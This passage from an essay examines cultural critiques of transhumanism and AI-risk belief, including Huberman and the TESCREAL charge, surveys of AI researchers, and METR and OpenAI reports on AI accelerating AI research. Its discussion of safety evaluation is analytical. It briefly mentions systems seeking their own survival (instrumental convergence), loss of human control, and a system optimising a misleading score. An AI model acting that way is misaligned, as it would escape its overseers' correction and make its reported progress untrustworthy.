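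Elon Musk's behavior fits this description well. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems, and about three months later he founded an AI company. The description does not fit Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres and one of their main targets want much the same policy. Brennan complains that Torres never explains how to enforce the moratorium. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) maps the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). It lists the TESCREAL charge among accusations of failed integrity. Such an accusation concerns the people giving the warning, and the danger they warn of could be real whatever their motives.

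Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they trace the funding. Thiel gave more than US$1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. DeepMind's founders approached him after a 2010 conference on the Singularity, and he invested in their AI company. Musk, Thiel and others pledged US$1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised US$704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including US$500 million from companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist. These companies probably would not have started when they did if nobody had cared about superintelligence.

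Ideology explains their later growth less well. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment then reportedly grew to US$10 billion. An investor could see the commercial appeal without ever having heard of the Singularity. "Drive" therefore seems a fair word for the ideologies' role before there was much money to be made, but too strong for their role now.

Huberman is also worried about this concentration of power, more than her introduction suggests. In her conclusion (pp. 226 and 229–234) she criticises the movement's wealth and political influence. She ends the economics chapter by asking whether the transhumanist future would bring radical abundance or pervasive inequality. She sounds a little uneasy even in the dedication, where she hopes that there will always be "a place for humanity" in the future of her sons and students.

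Huberman shares a target with Gebru and Torres, but her criticisms mostly concern the society that transhumanists would create and the few people who would get to design it. Gebru and Torres start with people whom AI companies have already harmed. A researcher who works from transhumanists' books and conventions is unlikely to learn about Kenyan data labellers, because futurists seldom write about them. But Huberman can explain why the future transhumanists describe appeals to people who are neither rich nor prejudiced, a question in which Gebru and Torres show little interest. Torres joked about their priorities to Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, saying they had started a podcast on the subject to destroy the TESCREAL movement, then admitting that this was a bit too grandiose.

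### Effective altruists and longtermists

None of Huberman's chapter or section headings mentions effective altruism, longtermism or the rationalist community. Leaving out longtermism is understandable, since Greaves and MacAskill set out the strong version only in 2019, when her book was nearly due. But the rationalists' main website, LessWrong, dates from 2009, and effective altruists had an organisation in Oxford by 2011. Both groups were much more involved in the debate about AI than the grinders were.

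Longtermists have a reason to fear extinction that Huberman's two explanations do not cover. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would save 10³⁴ lives on average, compared with the eight billion people now alive. Torres objects that anyone who took this arithmetic seriously could justify almost any harm to people living today.

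Brennan replies that philosophers mostly treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and that effective altruists still pay for malaria nets. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. People who think AI may well cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about climate change.

This is right when the risk is large. A one per cent chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone in the far future. But Brennan's example shows that philosophy matters when the risk is smaller. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says this should lead most people to give climate change somewhat more priority, but should make a longtermist seriously consider a temporary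 ban on aeroplanes. At one chance in a billion, the expected deaths among people now alive fall to eight, and only counting the trillions of people not yet born could justify reorganising one's life around the danger. Brennan says no significant number of people who worry about AI are relying on odds like that.

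## Can a cultural account show whether claims about superintelligence are true?

How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it with much confidence. A person's friends, hopes and profession may explain why they give a high or low estimate. The estimate may also influence what they do, as well as the actions of investors and governments that hear it. But someone could know all of this without knowing whether the estimate was right.

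Huberman studies why transhumanists hold their beliefs and what effects those beliefs have, and she deliberately leaves aside whether they are true (p. 3). This is a reasonable division of labour, but her defence of it on page 11 goes too far. She groups "good or bad" with "right or wrong" and says anthropologists have begun to move past such "unproductive binaries and value judgments". Whether people should want to live for a thousand years is a value judgement, but the claim that machines will be better than every human AI researcher by 2030 is either right or wrong, and plenty of people could make better plans if they knew which.

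### When does a belief's origin count against it?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about a molecule, but later chemists established by other means that benzene is a ring. Likewise, machines could still overtake us even if the Singularity resembles the Rapture and the people who first predicted it were frightened of nuclear war or fond of science fiction.

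A belief's origin does count against it if the process that produced the belief would have produced it whatever the evidence. For example, someone who sees a clock showing four and then learns that it has stopped loses their reason for thinking it is four o'clock, though it might happen to be four. Such an origin can show that a belief lacks support, but it can't show that the belief is false, and better evidence from elsewhere can restore the support.

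The argument has some force against the Extropians, who listed "dynamic optimism" among their principles. People committed to optimism will probably expect wonderful machines however the research is going. It has less force against Moravec and Kurzweil, who argued from the falling price of computing power, since a long stall in that trend would have counted against their predictions. Critics also have to apply the argument to sceptics. An anthropologist with a professional habit of finding continuity may doubt that a sharp break is coming because of that habit, rather than because of anything to do with computers.

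In May 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged a claim separately from the argument for it. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and the model's record since release indicated that the model could not do such work.

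### Can a vision of the future help to make it?

Huberman makes stronger claims about the effects of visions of the future. She takes the idea of the "technological imagination" partly from the scholar Anne Balsamo, who argues that people first produce the future in their imaginations (p. 7). Huberman writes that even a far-fetched vision could influence the world we inherit if transhumanists circulate it widely enough. In her conclusion (pp. 231–235), she describes how this might work. Visions attract investors, wealth brings political influence, and prizes and fellowships draw talented people out of universities and into start-ups. Peter Diamandis, whose XPRIZE Foundation offers some of those prizes, told an interviewer that his mentors were characters in science fiction novels.

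Diamandis's testimony is evidence of what he thinks motivated him, but it doesn't show that he wouldn't have founded his companies without the novels. Many people read the same novels and didn't start companies. To test Huberman's claim, a historian could compare technologies that looked equally feasible and profitable but had very different numbers of enthusiasts, and see whether the ones with more enthusiasts got funding sooner. The most useful cases would be investments made before there was anything to sell. Thiel's early investment in DeepMind is one, but it can't test the claim without other cases to compare it with.

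A vision can also lead people to try something without ensuring that they succeed. Huberman repeats an estimate (p. 233) that Silicon Valley's anti-ageing industry would take in $85.6 billion by 2022. That much money would pay for many experiments, but they won't stop ageing if the biology is too hard.

So how a belief affects its own truth depends on what the belief is about. If enough rich people believe that companies will spend enormous sums trying to build superintelligence, companies will. But believing that a superintelligence would be easy to control does not make it so. A warning may even prevent the disaster it predicts by frightening developers into taking more care. It will then look foolish, although it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

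### Utopia, doom and "splitting"

Huberman observes (pp. 230–231) that many transhumanists expect the future to be either wonderful or catastrophic, or swing between the two. She suspects this is what psychoanalysts call "splitting", a defence against anxiety in which a person treats something with good and bad sides as all good or all bad. Her example is someone who calls her boyfriend a hero one day and a zero the next. Huberman would prefer people to keep both the good and bad possibilities in mind, and she recommends cautious optimism.

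The example works because we assume the boyfriend is neither a hero nor a zero. But some things do turn out either very well or very badly. A bomb-disposal officer who expects either to survive or to be killed is not defending herself against ambivalence. If Bostrom is right that our fate would depend on the goals of a far more powerful machine, there may not be many middling outcomes. Huberman says that the future is "neither all good nor all bad but rather fundamentally uncertain" (p. 230). But an uncertain future need not be a mixed one, just as a coin toss is uncertain but has only two outcomes. To diagnose splitting, she needs to know that the future will be mixed, and that is the kind of question she had set aside.

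Part of her suggestion can still be tested, because a person who is splitting should find it hard to take both possibilities seriously at once. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked how good or bad the long-run effects on humanity would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 64 per cent gave a probability above zero to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

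"Above zero" includes anyone who gave one per cent to each extreme, so other figures from the survey are more informative. About 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of researchers put it at 10 per cent or more. They answered before the large advances of the past three years, but their answers do not look like splitting.

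An older survey found more of the certainty that Huberman describes. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 11 per cent of the researchers who responded in 2019 were certain that the effects would be good. Overconfidence alone may explain their certainty, without any hidden anxiety.

Surveys of AI researchers can only partly test her idea, because she was writing about transhumanists, and most people who publish at AI conferences are not transhumanists. A form with several boxes also encourages people to spread their answers, and someone who is calm when filling it in may be in despair a few days later. To catch that change, a researcher would have to question the same transhumanists repeatedly, ideally after both good and bad news. The 2019 survey included 49 people who had also answered in 2016, and on average their forecasts had not changed significantly, but those forecasts were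 about when the machines would arrive, not whether they would be good for us.

A survey's results also depend on who replies. Bostrom and Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reproduce an invitation they sent to leading AI researchers before 2014. They urged recipients to answer even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", and said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. Mentioning the book may have put off some of the sceptics whose answers they needed.

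Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is closer to the people Huberman had in mind. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause until safety work catches up. His view is alarming, but he considers both outcomes and says what could change the odds.

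### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The Singularity depends on machines helping to build better machines. If someone claimed that this had begun, Huberman would probably ask why the idea appeals to the people who hold it. She might point out that a machine that keeps improving itself is the purest form of the Extropians' "perpetual progress."

Gebru and Torres would ask who gains when a company announces that its products are helping to improve themselves. They might be struck by the timing of two OpenAI posts in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described its progress in speeding up research just as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration.

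Both lines of questioning could produce true and interesting answers whether or not AI was speeding anything up. Finding out whether it was requires examining the research itself. METR staff did this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI.

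The estimate is rough and rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

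Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Gebru and Torres's suspicion of AI companies is useful here, because the company with the most at stake decided what the public could see.

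But we can't tell from suspicion alone which way the company would distort the truth. It might exaggerate the speed-up to impress investors, or play it down to avoid new safety obligations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

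OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of the research tasks its staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that their performance was uneven. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding jobs needed to run finished models.

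The 46 per cent refers to tasks that researchers chose to hand over to the agents, so it doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. It could also mislead as a measure of progress, because if researchers trusted the agents more and gave them harder jobs, the success rate might fall even as the agents improved.

The two companies were measured in different ways, one of them by its own staff, and both sets of figures indicate that AI is already speeding up AI research. The size of the speedup is less certain. It may stay uncertain because the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

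### How far will the speed-up go?

A doubling of pace is far short of the Singularity, but Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks developers will get there quickly. Earlier in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

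His main reason is that AI has recently solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. He thinks AI research suits machines, as mathematics does, because they can check their own ideas. A developer can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text it has not seen. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI companies mostly need methods that work, and can manage without new theory.

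Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a system can raise its score without getting better at what the score was meant to track. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. This is a good reply for advances whose value is already established, but it is less reassuring about a system that has to choose its next experiment from a misleading score.

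In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10 to 20 per cent. He means that AI systems would get so much better at using a fixed stock of chips and data that they might make ten years of progress in about six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such a rapid takeoff above 50 per cent and thinks companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027.

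They disagree about whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress will slow down. The doubling at Anthropic is compatible with either view. It would help to know how fast a company could improve its models with AI researchers but no additional chips.

These people know the same arguments and appear on the same podcast, so their shared culture can't explain why one expects full automation in 2027 and another in 2040. Patel's forecast also seems to have responded to evidence, since he changed it after seeing new results. But he also spent those months arguing with people who expected superintelligence soon, and it is hard to know how much of the change was due to them.

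### Does the worry still belong to one subculture?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community. They argued that this community sustained itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and that its members had then spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

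If this is right, people should be careful about treating the number of researchers who worry about AI as evidence of the danger. A hundred researchers who learned to worry from the same forum have not made a hundred independent judgments. But the community's habits do not make its members wrong, and people in most scientific fields also train one another, award one another prizes and read the same things.

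Concern about AI has since spread well beyond people who use the community's vocabulary. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. That idea is central to the community's case for worrying, so most of Field's experts had presumably become concerned for other reasons, or had picked up the conclusion without the argument.

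Governments are involved too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and thirty countries nominated advisers for its first full edition in January 2025. The report described disagreement among experts about whether people would lose control of AI, rather than adopting the subculture's view. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

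OpenAI's Pachocki now hopes that the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules. He is hardly an outsider to the debate, since his company was founded by people who took superintelligence seriously. METR has similar roots, as it began as a project of a research centre that Christiano founded. These ties don't discredit its finding about Anthropic, but they make the redactions a more serious problem, because researchers with no ties to the community cannot repeat the analysis.
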